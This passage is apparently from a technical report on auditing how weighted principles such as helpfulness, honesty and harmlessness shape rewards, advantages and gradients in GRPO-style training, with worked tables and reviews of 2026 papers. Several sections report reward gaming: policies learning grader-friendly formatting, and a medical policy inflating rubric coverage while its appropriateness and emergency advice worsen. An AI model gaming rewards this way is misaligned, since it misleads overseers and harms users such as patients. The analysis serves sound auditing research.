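Contributions can show that a reward came from the honesty head, but not why that head scored the response highly. *reward-lens* looked for causes further inside a model by comparing how much each of its 64 internal parts adds to a score with the effect of swapping that part's activity between a better and a worse response.

The two measures ranked the parts very differently. Across three qualities, the average correlation between the rankings was −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027 for ArmoRM. On Skywork's helpfulness pair, one part of the last layer added 5.60 points to the difference between the scores, more than any other part, but swapping it had almost no effect. Swapping the equivalent part of the first layer changed the score by 30.31 points.

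These results are compatible because the first measure counts only what each part adds directly. An early part may add little, but every later layer builds on its output. Late parts may add a lot and still make little difference when swapped, because other parts carry similar information. The averages are rough, since each correlation comes from a single pair of responses and the six values ranged from −0.445 to +0.125.

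The finding does not undermine the contributions calculated for A and B, because they split the reward after the heads have produced their scores, and no later layer can compensate if an auditor removes one. One exception is ArmoRM's length correction, which subtracts part of the verbosity score from the other heads' scores, so a change in the verbosity score also changes their contributions.

### From a reward to an advantage

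Training acts on a response's advantage, not directly on its reward. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, calculates the advantage as in the earlier log entry, by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If the reward is a weighted sum, the advantage splits by principle as well. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, write it as a sum of parts that share one denominator. With the weights shown, it is

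A_i = Σ w_k · (s_ik − average score on k) / standard deviation of the rewards

where s_ik is response i's score on principle k, and w_k is the principle's weight.

Suppose a developer weights harmlessness at 0.6, helpfulness at 0.3 and honesty at 0.1. The policy writes four responses to a harmless question, and all four get full marks for harmlessness.

| Response | Harmlessness (0.6) | Helpfulness (0.3) | Honesty (0.1) | Reward |
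|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.73 |

The average reward is 0.83 and the standard deviation is 0.0616. The average helpfulness score is 0.6, so helpfulness adds 0.3 × (0.9 − 0.6) / 0.0616, or 1.46, to the advantage of response 1. The other parts of the advantage are calculated the same way.

| Response | From harmlessness | From helpfulness | From honesty | Advantage |
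|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | +1.46 | −0.49 | +0.97 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.49 | +0.49 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | +0.49 | +0.16 | +0.65 |
| 4 | 0 | −1.46 | −0.16 | −1.62 |

Harmlessness provides more than two thirds of every reward but contributes nothing to any advantage. Raising its weight from 0.6 to 6 would leave all four advantages unchanged. Training reinforces response 1 most strongly, although it is the least honest of the four. Response 2 has an advantage of zero because its honesty exactly makes up for its lack of helpfulness.

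An auditor who added up rewards would conclude that the developer was mainly training for harmlessness, even though this update mostly trained the policy to be helpful. Harmlessness may have shaped the policy earlier, when some responses failed on it, and it would affect updates again if the policy began to write harmful answers.

### How often a principle drops out

A criterion is saturated when every response in a group satisfies it, and unreachable when none does. Either way, it contributes nothing to the advantages. *RuACT* (2026) reports how often this happened during GRPO training of Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on medical questions with pass-or-fail criteria. Of 122,768 observations, each covering one criterion and one group of responses, 35.69% were saturated and 25.19% were unreachable. About 61% of the entries in an auditor's table of advantages would therefore be zero, regardless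 of how the criteria were weighted.

*Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) looked instead at whole groups in which every response earned the same reward, and found that this almost always happened because every response met all the criteria. The two results are compatible because a group can have some unreachable criteria and still get a training signal from others.

A zero can hide differences in quality between responses. When another judge graded responses on a scale from 0 to 1, it found such differences under 71% of the saturated criteria and 29% of the unreachable ones. Pass-or-fail grading had kept these differences out of training, and an auditor reading a log of the grades would miss them too.

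RuACT's remedies restore some of the lost signal but complicate the log. When a criterion is saturated, a language model proposes narrower ones, and the system keeps up to three that separate the current responses. The narrower criteria share the original's weight and can differ from group to group, so a log that recorded only the original criterion would omit the distinctions that drove the update.

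When a criterion is unreachable, the system adds it to the prompt of a frozen copy of the policy. In a test with 100 such criteria, this raised the share of responses that satisfied them from 1.13% to 91.25%. If the guided response earns a higher reward than all the ordinary ones, training pushes the policy, which doesn't see the criterion, to imitate the copy's word choices. The policy trained with both remedies later satisfied 42.86% of the initially unreachable criteria unaided, compared with 35.02% after ordinary GRPO. The imitation works through a separate training objective, so a criterion can influence the policy even when its share of every advantage is zero. An auditor would therefore need a record of both objectives.

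Adding up rewards can still reveal a badly designed rule. In *What Does Post-Training Change in Multilingual Reasoning?* (2026), a policy earned credit for answering in the right language as well as for being correct. Wrong answers that earned language credit received between 44% and 82% of all reward. The next phase of training removed that credit. This share shows how much reward went to those wrong answers, but not how strongly the rule trained the policy to produce them. If every response in a group had earned the same language credit, that credit would have canceled out of the advantages.

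### Different scores with the same advantage

Even when responses score differently on a principle, the advantage may not show how their scores differ. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two responses, each scored 0 or 1 on two principles. GRPO adds each response's two scores before calculating the advantages. GDPO, the method the paper proposes, normalizes each principle's scores separately and then adds the results.

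| Total scores | GRPO advantages | GDPO advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71 and +0.71 | −0.71 and +0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71 and +0.71 | −1.41 and +1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71 and +0.71 | −0.71 and +0.71 |

These advantages are 0.71 because Liu and colleagues use the standard deviation that divides by one less than the number of responses. They would be 1 with the standard deviation used in the four-response example.

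Under GRPO, an auditor who saw only the advantages could not tell whether the better response passed one more principle than the other or two more. With the separate scores, the auditor can tell, and can split each advantage exactly between the principles. If the better response passed one more, that principle accounts for its whole advantage of +0.71. If it passed two more, each accounts for about +0.35, although passing either one still adds 1 to the reward. A principle's share of the advantage therefore depends on the other principles' scores in the same group.

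This happens because all the principles share a denominator. Hu and colleagues show that its square is the sum of the variances of each principle's scores and the covariances between them, which measure how far the scores rise and fall together. In their three-reward example, one reward varies over a much larger range than the others and accounts for 91.1% of that sum, so it largely determines how much the other two count in the advantage.

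GDPO removes this dependence by giving each principle its own denominator:

A_i = Σ w_k · (s_ik − average score on k) / standard deviation of the scores on k

It then rescales the advantages across the whole batch of prompts to keep their size stable. This divides every part by the same number, so the proportions stay the same, but an auditor can reproduce the advantages used in training only if the log includes that number.

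Separate denominators can also magnify trivial differences. If four responses score 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51 for honesty, GDPO treats them exactly as if they had scored 0, 0, 0 and 1. If the extra 0.01 is noise from the judge, it has as much influence as a real difference in honesty. Saturated principles remain at zero because the responses all score the same on them.

Liu and colleagues also argue that GDPO can provide a training signal when the totals are equal. In their example, three responses score 1, 1 and 0 on one principle and 0, 0 and 1 on the other. If the principles are weighted equally, this example does not support the claim, because the normalized scores for the two principles are exact opposites and cancel when GDPO adds them. An auditor could still see from the separate scores that the principles were in conflict.

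Another option is to leave out the standard deviation. In the two-response example, the advantages are then ±0.5 when one principle separates the responses and ±1 when both do. This version is the easiest to audit, because each principle's contribution to the advantage is its weight times the difference between the response's score and the average score on that principle. But when Liu and colleagues used this method to train a model to use software tools, the model did not learn to follow the required format.

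GDPO did better than GRPO on tool use, math and coding, with gains of up to 6.3 percentage points on a difficult math competition. CorrGRPO keeps the sum of scores but replaces the covariances in the denominator with correlations, so that rewards with a large range no longer dominate the denominator. Hu and colleagues tested CorrGRPO on coding with four sizes of model and found that it had a higher average pass rate than both GRPO and GDPO at every size. Developers therefore have practical reasons to choose between formulas that give the same principle different shares of the advantage.

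The choice of formula can also override the published weights. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (2026) adapts GDPO to groups of related criteria, such as all those about accuracy. Each group counts equally toward the advantage, no matter how many criteria it contains or what weights they have. An auditor who knew the weights but not the formula would miscalculate how much each group contributed.

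### From an advantage to a change in the model

An update changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine what it writes. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the gradient, the direction in which GRPO moves them, as

gradient = (1/G) · Σ A_i · ψ_i

Here G is the number of responses, and ψ_i is the direction that makes response i more likely. Because each advantage splits by principle, the gradient does too. *CompoWorld* (2026), which trains agents to complete tasks graded on a list of requirements, derives this split for each requirement. The split is exact only at the start of an update, when the policy is still the one that generated the responses.

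After the first step, each principle's effect depends on the others. GRPO uses clipping to limit how far one update can change the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word). *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) shows that once a token passes the limit, it contributes nothing further to the gradient. Whether a token reaches the limit depends on the total advantage and on the steps already taken, so removing the honesty score could change which tokens the helpfulness score still affects.

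Other parts of the update belong to no principle. Many developers add a KL penalty for moving too far from a reference model, often the policy as it was before this stage of training. *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026) writes this penalty as a separate term in the gradient. Common training software also uses gradients from earlier updates to adjust the size of each parameter's step, so each update partly reflects the scores of previous batches.

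Even an exact share of the gradient would not show what the policy learned from a principle. According to *CoCA* (2026), standard training combines the judgments on separate criteria into one advantage and applies it to every token in the response. In the four-response example, helpfulness adds +1.46 to the advantage of response 1, which pushes up the probability of the whole text, including the sentences that earned it a low honesty score. Honesty contributes −0.49, which pushes down the probability of the useful sentences as well as the misleading ones. *SetGRPO* (2026) points out that advantages set how much each response counts, but the direction of the update also depends on the responses themselves.

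Training on a principle's score can therefore teach a model something other than what the principle's label describes. If the more honest responses in a batch are also shorter, honesty's share of the advantage will encourage short answers. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found something similar in policies trained briefly to answer math questions correctly. One policy, trained on grade-school problems, improved on a harder test by 13 percentage points under strict grading but by only 3 points under lenient grading. Most of the 13-point gain came from putting answers in a form the strict grader could read, although the reward was for correct answers.

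Rewarding one principle can also improve the behavior that another is meant to control. *ORPG* (2026) calculated separate gradients for usefulness and harmlessness and measured the angle between them. The average cosine of this angle was positive through most of training, so a small step toward higher usefulness scores would usually have raised the harmlessness scores too. If the policy became less harmful, the usefulness reward could have caused some of the improvement.

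### Linking behavior to the rewards behind it

From a complete log, an auditor can calculate each principle's exact share of every advantage, but not its share of a later change in behavior. All the principles change the same parameters, and an update based on one set of prompts affects answers to many others. Each update also affects the responses the policy writes next, which become the data for further training.

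The most direct way to measure a principle's effect is to train the model again without it. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) did this for a model that learned to use software tools from five reward components. Removing the component that rewarded choosing the right tool lowered the score on a test of multi-step tasks by 6 points. Removing the one that rewarded supplying the right inputs lowered the score on a different test by 4.2 points but raised the multi-step score, apparently because the model used tools more aggressively. A component can therefore improve one behavior while making another worse, so a single percentage would not describe its effect.

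Retraining without a principle shows what the run would have produced without it, including indirect effects. Each principle tested needs another run, and small changes can have large effects. In *The Policy Cliff* (2025), researchers trained two versions of a large model on the same data in the same proportions, but slightly changed one of several reward models. The resulting policies differed greatly. A principle with a tiny share of the advantages could therefore have a large effect on the finished model.

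Methods that need less compute try to divide up the change without retraining. *Why Summaries Turn Neutral* (Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues, 2026) investigated why models trained on human feedback wrote less emotional summaries. It split the gradient into parts from the reward, the KL penalty and clipping, and concluded that the penalty accounts for about 82% of the negative influence on emotional words. The paper's figures don't support that conclusion, because the positive and negative shares add up to 100% within each part. They show that 82% of the penalty's own influence was negative, compared with 58% of the reward's, but not which of the two had the larger effect.

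Krasitskii and colleagues have better evidence from varying the strength of the penalty. As they increased it fourfold, the variation in sentiment fell from 0.184 to 0.073. This is surprising because a stronger penalty should keep the summaries closer to those of the model before reinforcement learning, whose variation was 0.210. The method also treats the reward as a single part, so an auditor would have to extend it to separate honesty from helpfulness.

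Another approach looks for the responses that taught a behavior. If it worked, an auditor could then use the log to see which principles had reinforced those responses. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tested it on a small model with a planted behavior, so the correct explanation was known. A bonus reward early in training had taught the model to answer the made-up word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". In a similar earlier experiment, retraining without the responses that had earned the bonus reduced the behavior by 15 to 35 percentage points, while removing the same number of other responses had no effect.

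Within the training steps where the bonus was active, every method did about as well as random guessing at finding the responsible responses. Across all steps, methods based on gradients appeared to find them at more than four times the rate expected by chance, but a control that ignored the behavior and ranked steps only by gradient size did about as well. In GRPO, a group whose rewards are all equal adds nothing to the gradient, and the bonus made rewards unequal in more groups. Large gradients therefore marked the steps where the bonus was active, but not the responses that had earned it.

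Nautiyal then tried to trace the behavior to individual responses, but the results changed between training runs and even when the same model wrote a new set of responses. The behavior itself also varied, appearing on 100%, 40% and 70% of test prompts in three runs with the same settings. Results for the planted word alone were more consistent. In all three runs, its gradient pointed in the direction that made the behavior more likely. This suggests that tracing individual words may work better than tracing whole responses, although whether a response is honest rarely depends on a single word.

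These methods measure the effects of one update at a time, but a response can also have delayed effects. In *RL-IF*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) found examples in a simulated moon-landing game that seemed harmful when the program learned from them but helped in the long run. They developed an estimate of an example's influence that includes its effects on later updates and on the new data that the changed policy produces. They then removed sets of examples, retrained, and compared the results with the estimates. On two simulated robot tasks, the correlations were only 0.19 and 0.22, compared with 0.06 and 0.14 for a simpler method. The test covered just two rounds of training, and the programs were not language models.

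Developers could make tracing easier by keeping the effects of different rewards separate from the start. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) trains a separate part of the policy for each reward and combines the parts when the model writes an answer. Answers were most often correct when the correctness part had the highest weight, and best formatted when the format part did. An auditor could change a principle's weight in the same way and observe the effect without retraining the model. The separation is incomplete, because the policy also has a shared part that learns what to avoid from all the rewards. The separate parts also learn from responses written by the combined policy, so each reward still affects the data used to train the others.

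## Contesting the weight given to a principle

Helpfulness decided the comparison between responses A and B, so a critic might object that it counted for too much. The developer gave helpfulness a weight of 0.5 and honesty 0.3. These are nominal weights, the numbers written into the aggregation rule. A principle's effective weight is its influence on the reward or the training update after accounting for the scale, spread and correlation of the scores. The two can differ widely, so a critic who disputes only the nominal weight may get it changed without any effect on training.

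A critic can test the objection in four steps:

1. Find the nominal weight, and find out who or what set it.
2. Estimate the effective weight.
3. Calculate how far the weight would have to move to change the system's decisions.
4. Retrain the policy with the new weight and test how it behaves.

Only retraining needs much computing. A good log and some labeled responses are enough for the rest.

### Reasons for choosing a weight and for fitting one

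Some weights are value judgments, and research on composite indicators, such as the Human Development Index, offers a way to discuss them. A composite indicator combines several measurements into one number, usually with a weighted sum. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, point out that the ratio of two weights in such a sum is a rate of exchange. If helpfulness has a weight of 0.5 and honesty 0.3, a response that loses 0.3 points on helpfulness must gain 0.5 points on honesty to keep the same total score. Anyone can dispute that trade, and the developer can defend it by citing the constitution or the effects on users.

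Other weights, like those from ArmoRM's gating network, come from fitting a model to preference data. The only reason to give honesty a weight of 0.3 is then that other weights predicted the preferences less well. A critic can ask whose preferences they were, or show that the weights predict badly on new data. Arguing that honesty ought to count for more doesn't rebut a claim about prediction. But good prediction also doesn't show that training should reward whatever people or models prefer. Gaebler and colleagues, for example, replaced the fitted weight on flattery.

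Statistical rules can also set weights without fitting them to preferences. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, had a language model rate responses on ten safety rules. They measured each rule's entropy, which is higher when ratings are spread more evenly over the possible values. Rules with higher entropy were worse at identifying the response that people preferred, with correlations between −0.84 and −0.96 depending on the dataset. ENCORE therefore gives such rules less weight:

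w_k = e^(−H_k/τ) / Σ e^(−H_j/τ)

Here H_k is the entropy of rule k, and τ, normally 2, controls how strongly entropy affects the weights. Suppose an honesty rule's ratings are spread evenly over five values, while 95% of responses get full marks on a privacy rule and the rest get zero. Their entropies are 1.61 and 0.20, so honesty gets a weight of 0.33 and privacy gets 0.67. Privacy therefore counts twice as much as honesty, without anyone having decided that it should.

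The developer can still defend these weights on grounds of accuracy. *Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the extended version of the paper, reports that ENCORE picked the better response in 88.5% of a benchmark's safety comparisons. The same heads scored 85.5% with equal weights and 86.0% with a trained gating network.

The theoretical argument for ENCORE is weaker. Li and colleagues prove that fitting would give almost no weight to a "maximally entropic" rule, which they take to mean one that does not rate better responses higher. But evenly spread ratings can still rate the better response higher every time, so high entropy alone does not make a rule useless. A rule that gave every response the same rating would have zero entropy and receive the largest weight, although it could never affect a comparison. Li and colleagues consider constant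 ratings unlikely from a capable judge. The case for ENCORE therefore depends on the correlation they observed across 10 to 20 safety rules, which may not hold for principles such as honesty and helpfulness.

Designers of composite indicators have faced a similar choice. Some used principal component analysis to set weights, but Paruolo and colleagues report that such weights are hard to interpret and leave out the value judgments behind an index. The designers of one index of product market regulation later switched to a simpler, more transparent method. *The Use of Information Entropy and Expert Opinion* proposes a compromise: experts set a minimum and maximum for each weight, and an optimization picks the values within those limits that best separate the things being ranked. An AI developer could do the same, defending the limits as value judgments and the exact weights on statistical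 grounds.

A system may also ignore the written weights during training. Yazdani and colleagues argue that a criterion's points specify how much it should count, not how well it distinguishes the current responses. Their system estimates each criterion's difficulty and how sharply it separates good responses from poor ones. It then finds the overall quality that best explains a response's pattern of passes and failures, and uses that as the reward. A policy trained on this reward satisfied 1.7 percentage points more criteria than one trained on the written points. But if a critic persuaded the developer to double the points for honesty, the reward would not change.

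### Why influence differs from the written weight

Paruolo and colleagues illustrate the problem with a university dean who gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administration. The table shows each measure's squared correlation with the total, which is the share of the total's variation that the measure accounts for by itself.

| Situation | Publications | Teaching | Administration |
|---|---|---|---|
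| Publications have seven times the variance of the others, and nothing correlates | 0.78 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| All three vary equally, and teaching and administration correlate at 0.7 | 0.23 | 0.66 | 0.66 |

In the first row, the dean mostly ranks people by publications. Putting all three measures on the same scale fixes that, but teaching and administration then dominate because they rise and fall together. *Purely analytic composites* (2026) makes the same point about equally weighted measures with equal spread, and calls for composites in which correlations do not change the weights.

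The term "effective weight" comes from work on test scores by Julian Stanley and Marilyn Wang in 1968. Applied to rewards, their formula is

effective weight of principle i = covariance of (w_i × score i) with the reward / variance of the reward

Paruolo and colleagues object to treating the results as shares because they can be negative, even though they add up to 1. They prefer to measure how much the variance of the total would fall on average if one component stayed fixed. When the relationship is linear, this equals the squared correlation between the component and the total. Critics who say that a principle has too much influence should say how they measured it, because different measures can give different answers.

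### Judges that separate some principles more sharply

A judge can also change a principle's influence by separating passes from failures more sharply on some criteria than on others. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, studied judges that score criteria in the same way as the RLBFF models. They call the gap between a criterion's average score on responses that satisfy it and its average score on those that do not its reward gain:

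Δ_k = average score when satisfied − average score when not satisfied

Satisfying a criterion therefore raises the expected reward by its weight times its gain, w_k × Δ_k. Suppose honesty has a weight of 0.3 and a gain of 10, while harmlessness has a weight of 0.2 and a gain of 20. Satisfying the honesty criterion adds 3 points on average and satisfying the harmlessness criterion adds 4, so harmlessness has more influence despite its lower weight. Such differences in gain are realistic, since gains averaged 22 with a standard deviation of about 9 when Mistral-7B was the judge.

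The obvious remedy is to rescale the scores so that every criterion has the same gain. Fan and colleagues did this using labels that recorded which criteria each response satisfied. They then measured how often the total reward ranked all the responses in a group correctly, meaning that responses that satisfied more criteria ranked higher.

| Judge and dataset | Groups ranked correctly, original scores | Groups ranked correctly, equal gains |
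|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, PointRubric | 75.3% | 70.3% |
| Mistral-7B, RubricHub-6 | 14.9% | 12.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, PointRubric | 84.9% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, RubricHub-6 | 37.0% | 22.0% |

Equalizing the gains made the rankings worse in every setting. It also lowered accuracy when the scores were probabilities, but had little effect on accuracy when they were pass/fail.

Rescaling the scores to equalize gains across criteria also magnifies errors. Suppose the judge's scores are typically off by 1 point. That error is a twentieth of a gain of 20 but half of a gain of 2, so after rescaling, errors on the criterion with the smaller gain count ten times as much. A developer can therefore answer a demand for equal gains by showing that rescaling would give unreliable judgments more influence.

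Uneven gains can still do harm. On PointRubric, Mistral-7B's scores ranked 99.0% of pairs correctly when the uneven gains favored the better response, but only 86.4% when they favored the worse one. Fan and colleagues propose limiting extreme scores instead. For each group of responses, their method finds a typical low score and a typical high score, and moves any score outside that range to the nearest end. This caps how much any criterion can contribute to the difference between two responses.

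Limiting the scores produced more correct rankings than the original scores in all four settings, raising the lowest Qwen result from 37.0% to 42.1%. A policy trained on the limited scores also scored 52.2 on a writing benchmark, compared with 45.8 for one trained on the original scores and 43.3 for the untrained model. The limits change with every group, so an auditor could reproduce the reward only if the log included them.

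In another experiment, the researchers used PointRubric's official weights (3 for hard requirements and 1 for softer ones) to define the correct ranking, then tried to reproduce that ranking from the judges' scores. Compared with equal weights, the official weights helped in four of ten settings, hurt in four and made no difference in two. Weights fitted on labeled examples helped in nine. Even if everyone agrees that hard requirements should count three times as much, applying those weights to the judges' scores may not produce the intended ranking. Fitted weights can sometimes reflect that judgment better, provided that people chose the ranking they are fitted to.

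### Principles whose scores rise and fall together

When honesty and harmlessness scores correlate, the variation they share enters the reward through both. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, calculate how this changes the weights. They normalize each reward separately, as GDPO does, and then split the normalized rewards into uncorrelated components, each matched as closely as possible to one reward. A weighted sum with nominal weights w applies these weights to the components:

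Σ^(1/2) w

Here Σ is the table of correlations, and Σ^(1/2) is its matrix square root. For two rewards with weights a and b and a correlation of ρ, the weight on the first component is

a × [√(1+ρ) + √(1−ρ)]/2 + b × [√(1+ρ) − √(1−ρ)]/2

Suppose honesty and harmlessness correlate at 0.8, helpfulness correlates with neither, and the weights are still 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The two square-root terms are 0.894 and 0.447, so the weight on harmlessness's component is 0.2 × 0.894 + 0.3 × 0.447, or 0.31. The table compares this with the effective weights from Stanley and Wang's formula, assuming all three scores have the same spread.

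| | Helpfulness | Honesty | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal weight | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Effective weight if nothing correlated | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| Effective weight at a correlation of 0.8 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Weight on the uncorrelated component | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.31 |

By either measure, the correlation makes harmlessness more influential relative to helpfulness. The effective weights differ from the nominal ones even without correlation, because variance depends on the squares of the weights, so not every gap between the first row and the others is a fault.

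Olaleye and colleagues measure the overall change by treating each set of weights as a direction and calculating the angle between the nominal weights and the weights on the components. An angle of zero means the proportions are unchanged. When they trained a model to use software tools, the angle was 9.6° with two rewards, 16.0° with three and 20.7° with four. The angle in the example here is about 9°.

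Whether this is a fault depends on what the developer meant by the weight. If 0.2 means that one more point of harmlessness adds 0.2 to the reward, a sum of the raw scores does that, whatever the correlation. The calculation for A and B used this meaning. If 0.2 is supposed to be the weight of the component that tracks harmlessness separately from the other principles, a sum of the raw scores gives that component too much weight. A developer who publishes weights should say which meaning applies.

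Olaleye and colleagues use the component-based meaning of weight. Their method, WAS-PO, multiplies the normalized rewards by Σ^(−1/2) before adding them. This removes the correlations between the rewards, so the nominal weights apply to the components. In the example, the weight on the original honesty score stays at 0.30, but the weight on the original harmlessness score falls to 0.07.

The correction can even make a weight negative. With two rewards whose weights are a and b, where a is larger, the smaller one reverses when

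ρ > 2ab / (a² + b²)

With published weights of 0.3 for honesty and 0.2 for harmlessness, the threshold is 0.92, so a correlation of 0.8 is safe. If the developer reduced the published harmlessness weight to 0.1, the threshold would fall to 0.6, below the correlation, and the resulting weight on the harmlessness score would be −0.07. Training would then favor the more harmful of two equally honest and helpful responses, despite the positive published weight.

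Olaleye and colleagues saw such a reversal in a math experiment that weighted correct answers at 1.0 and correct formatting at 0.3. The threshold was 0.55, and the two rewards correlated at about 0.98 early in training. The average format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13 while accuracy kept rising.

WAS-PO is not clearly better than GDPO. With three or four rewards, its training reward was higher in all ten paired runs, but it did no better on new prompts, and with four rewards its accuracy on them was about 0.03 lower. WAS-PO also changes how the rewards are normalized, and the researchers did not test that change separately with three or four rewards.

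Correlation between scores can also make it impossible for a developer to give each principle its intended importance. Paruolo and colleagues found that, for many of the indexes they studied, no set of non-negative weights would give each measure its stated importance. Suppose a reward used only the honesty score, giving harmlessness a weight of zero. If the two scores correlated at 0.8, harmlessness would still account for 0.8², or 64%, of the variation in the reward. Reducing that share would require a negative weight on harmlessness.

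Becker, Saisana and colleagues (2017), in *Weights and importance in composite indicators*, offer a way to check whether a weight is worth disputing. They predict one measure from all the others, then test how much of the total the unpredicted part accounts for. If nearly all of a measure's influence comes from its correlation with others, changing its weight may do little. A critic could run this check on the harmlessness scores before asking for a different weight.

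### How far a weight must move

The next step is to calculate how much weight would have to move from one principle to another to reverse a decision:

weight to move = winner's lead / (winner's lead on the principle that loses weight − winner's lead on the principle that gains it)

Response A beat response B by 0.01 overall. Before weighting, A scored 0.3 higher on helpfulness and 0.4 lower on honesty, so moving 0.01 / (0.3 + 0.4), or about 0.0143, of the weight from helpfulness to honesty would produce a tie. The weights would then be roughly 0.486 for helpfulness and 0.314 for honesty, and any further shift toward honesty would make B the winner.

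| Weight moves from | Weight moves to | Shift that produces a tie |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Honesty | 0.0143 |
| Helpfulness | Harmlessness | 0.025 |
| Harmlessness | Honesty | 0.033 |
| Honesty | Harmlessness | None, because A's lead grows |

Any moral argument for a weight of 0.5 would probably apply just as well to 0.486, so the developer can't reasonably defend A's win as a considered judgment about the value of honesty. But the narrow margin also makes the scores suspect, because B would have won with the original weights if the judge had given A 0.36 for honesty instead of 0.40. Before blaming the weight, a critic should check whether the judge's scores are accurate to within a few hundredths.

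One close comparison is weak evidence about a whole training run, so the critic should repeat the calculation for every pair in the log. If moving 0.05 of weight from helpfulness to honesty would reverse only 1% of decisions, the dispute may hardly matter, but if it would reverse 30%, the choice of weights strongly affected what the policy learned. When training uses groups of responses instead of pairs, the critic should recompute all the advantages and count how many change sign or change substantially.

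With a gating network, the critic also has to specify which prompts the new weight applies to. Adding 0.05 to the weight on honesty everywhere is a different proposal from adding it only on medical questions, and people could reasonably support one and reject the other.

### Retraining with the new weight

A critic can recompute the total scores in a log to see how the old responses would have scored under new weights. But a policy trained with those weights would write different responses, so only retraining can show whether its behavior would change as the critic expects.

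Liu and colleagues ran such a test in the study that introduced GDPO. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on math problems, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. They kept the weight on correctness at 1 and trained versions with weights of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 on length. Lowering the weight on length made correctness relatively more important, so the model should have produced more long answers to solve harder problems.

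Reducing the weight to 0.75 or 0.5 barely had that effect. On problems from the AIME, a difficult math competition, the share of answers over the limit changed by at most 1.3 percentage points and did not consistently rise. Only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the model learning to write short answers much more easily than to solve hard problems, so that training still optimized the length reward even at a reduced weight. In a smaller model, the length reward approached its maximum within about 100 training steps, while correctness fell at first.

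They then changed the rule so that only correct answers could earn the length reward. The table shows results on AIME problems after training with GDPO.

| | Correct answers | Answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| Separate length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Length reward only for correct answers | 57.7% | 12.3% |

When correctness and length had separate rewards, the model became slightly worse at the task the developers cared about most. Making the length reward depend on correctness improved performance on that task and still eliminated most of the overlong answers. It also made the effect of changing the weight on length more predictable. A critic who thinks correctness should come first may therefore achieve more by asking for this kind of condition than by asking for a different weight.

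Making one score conditional on another also changes the effective weights. In the tool-use experiments by Olaleye and colleagues, responses received nothing for format, length or structure unless they had earned some credit for accuracy. The researchers identify this condition as the main source of the correlations they measured. After adding such a condition, a developer should estimate the effective weights again.

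Retraining runs also need to be repeated. When Olaleye and colleagues repeated a run with the same settings and random seed, the average training reward differed by about 0.006, close to half the difference between WAS-PO and GDPO with two rewards. A developer who retrains once and sees a small change has not shown that the new weight caused it.

### When no reasonable weight protects a critical criterion

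A weighted sum lets strength on one criterion make up for failure on another. Suppose a medical rubric gives 3 points for telling a patient to seek emergency care and 1 point for each of ten minor pieces of advice. A response that gives all the minor advice but omits the emergency referral scores 10 out of 13. A response that includes the referral and six pieces of minor advice scores 9. The referral would have to be worth more than 10 points to ensure that minor advice could never make up for its absence, and that threshold would rise with each minor criterion added.

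*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found this kind of trade-off in policies trained on medical questions. It measured coverage, the score on detailed criteria similar to those used in training, and appropriateness, the score on physician-written criteria not used in training, such as whether a response states an emergency referral clearly. Training Qwen3-4B on a weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever," the trained policy wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both physicians' criteria for the case.

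The cause was detectable before training. When the researchers edited the untrained model's answers, mentioning a relevant item without analyzing it raised the weighted-sum reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. An auditor with access to the judge could run the same test before a developer spends money on training.

The researchers then trained policies with different rewards to find out what would restore appropriateness.

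| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum with half the response limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, in groups that must pass together | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, with one score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

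Neither changing the weights nor using shorter answers helped. Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 lost points. ProRubric, the method the paper proposes, also rewrites each group as a single description and adds a clause that cancels the group's credit for a failure such as delaying urgent care.

In a weighted sum, a policy earns the same amount for satisfying a criterion whatever else it does. If criteria are grouped so that all must pass together, the expected gain from improving one depends on the chance that the others pass. Suppose a group has three criteria, and two of them pass with independent probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4. Making the third certain to pass then adds at most 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%, of the group's weight to the expected reward. The policy therefore gains little from giving easy advice unless it also gets the difficult parts right.

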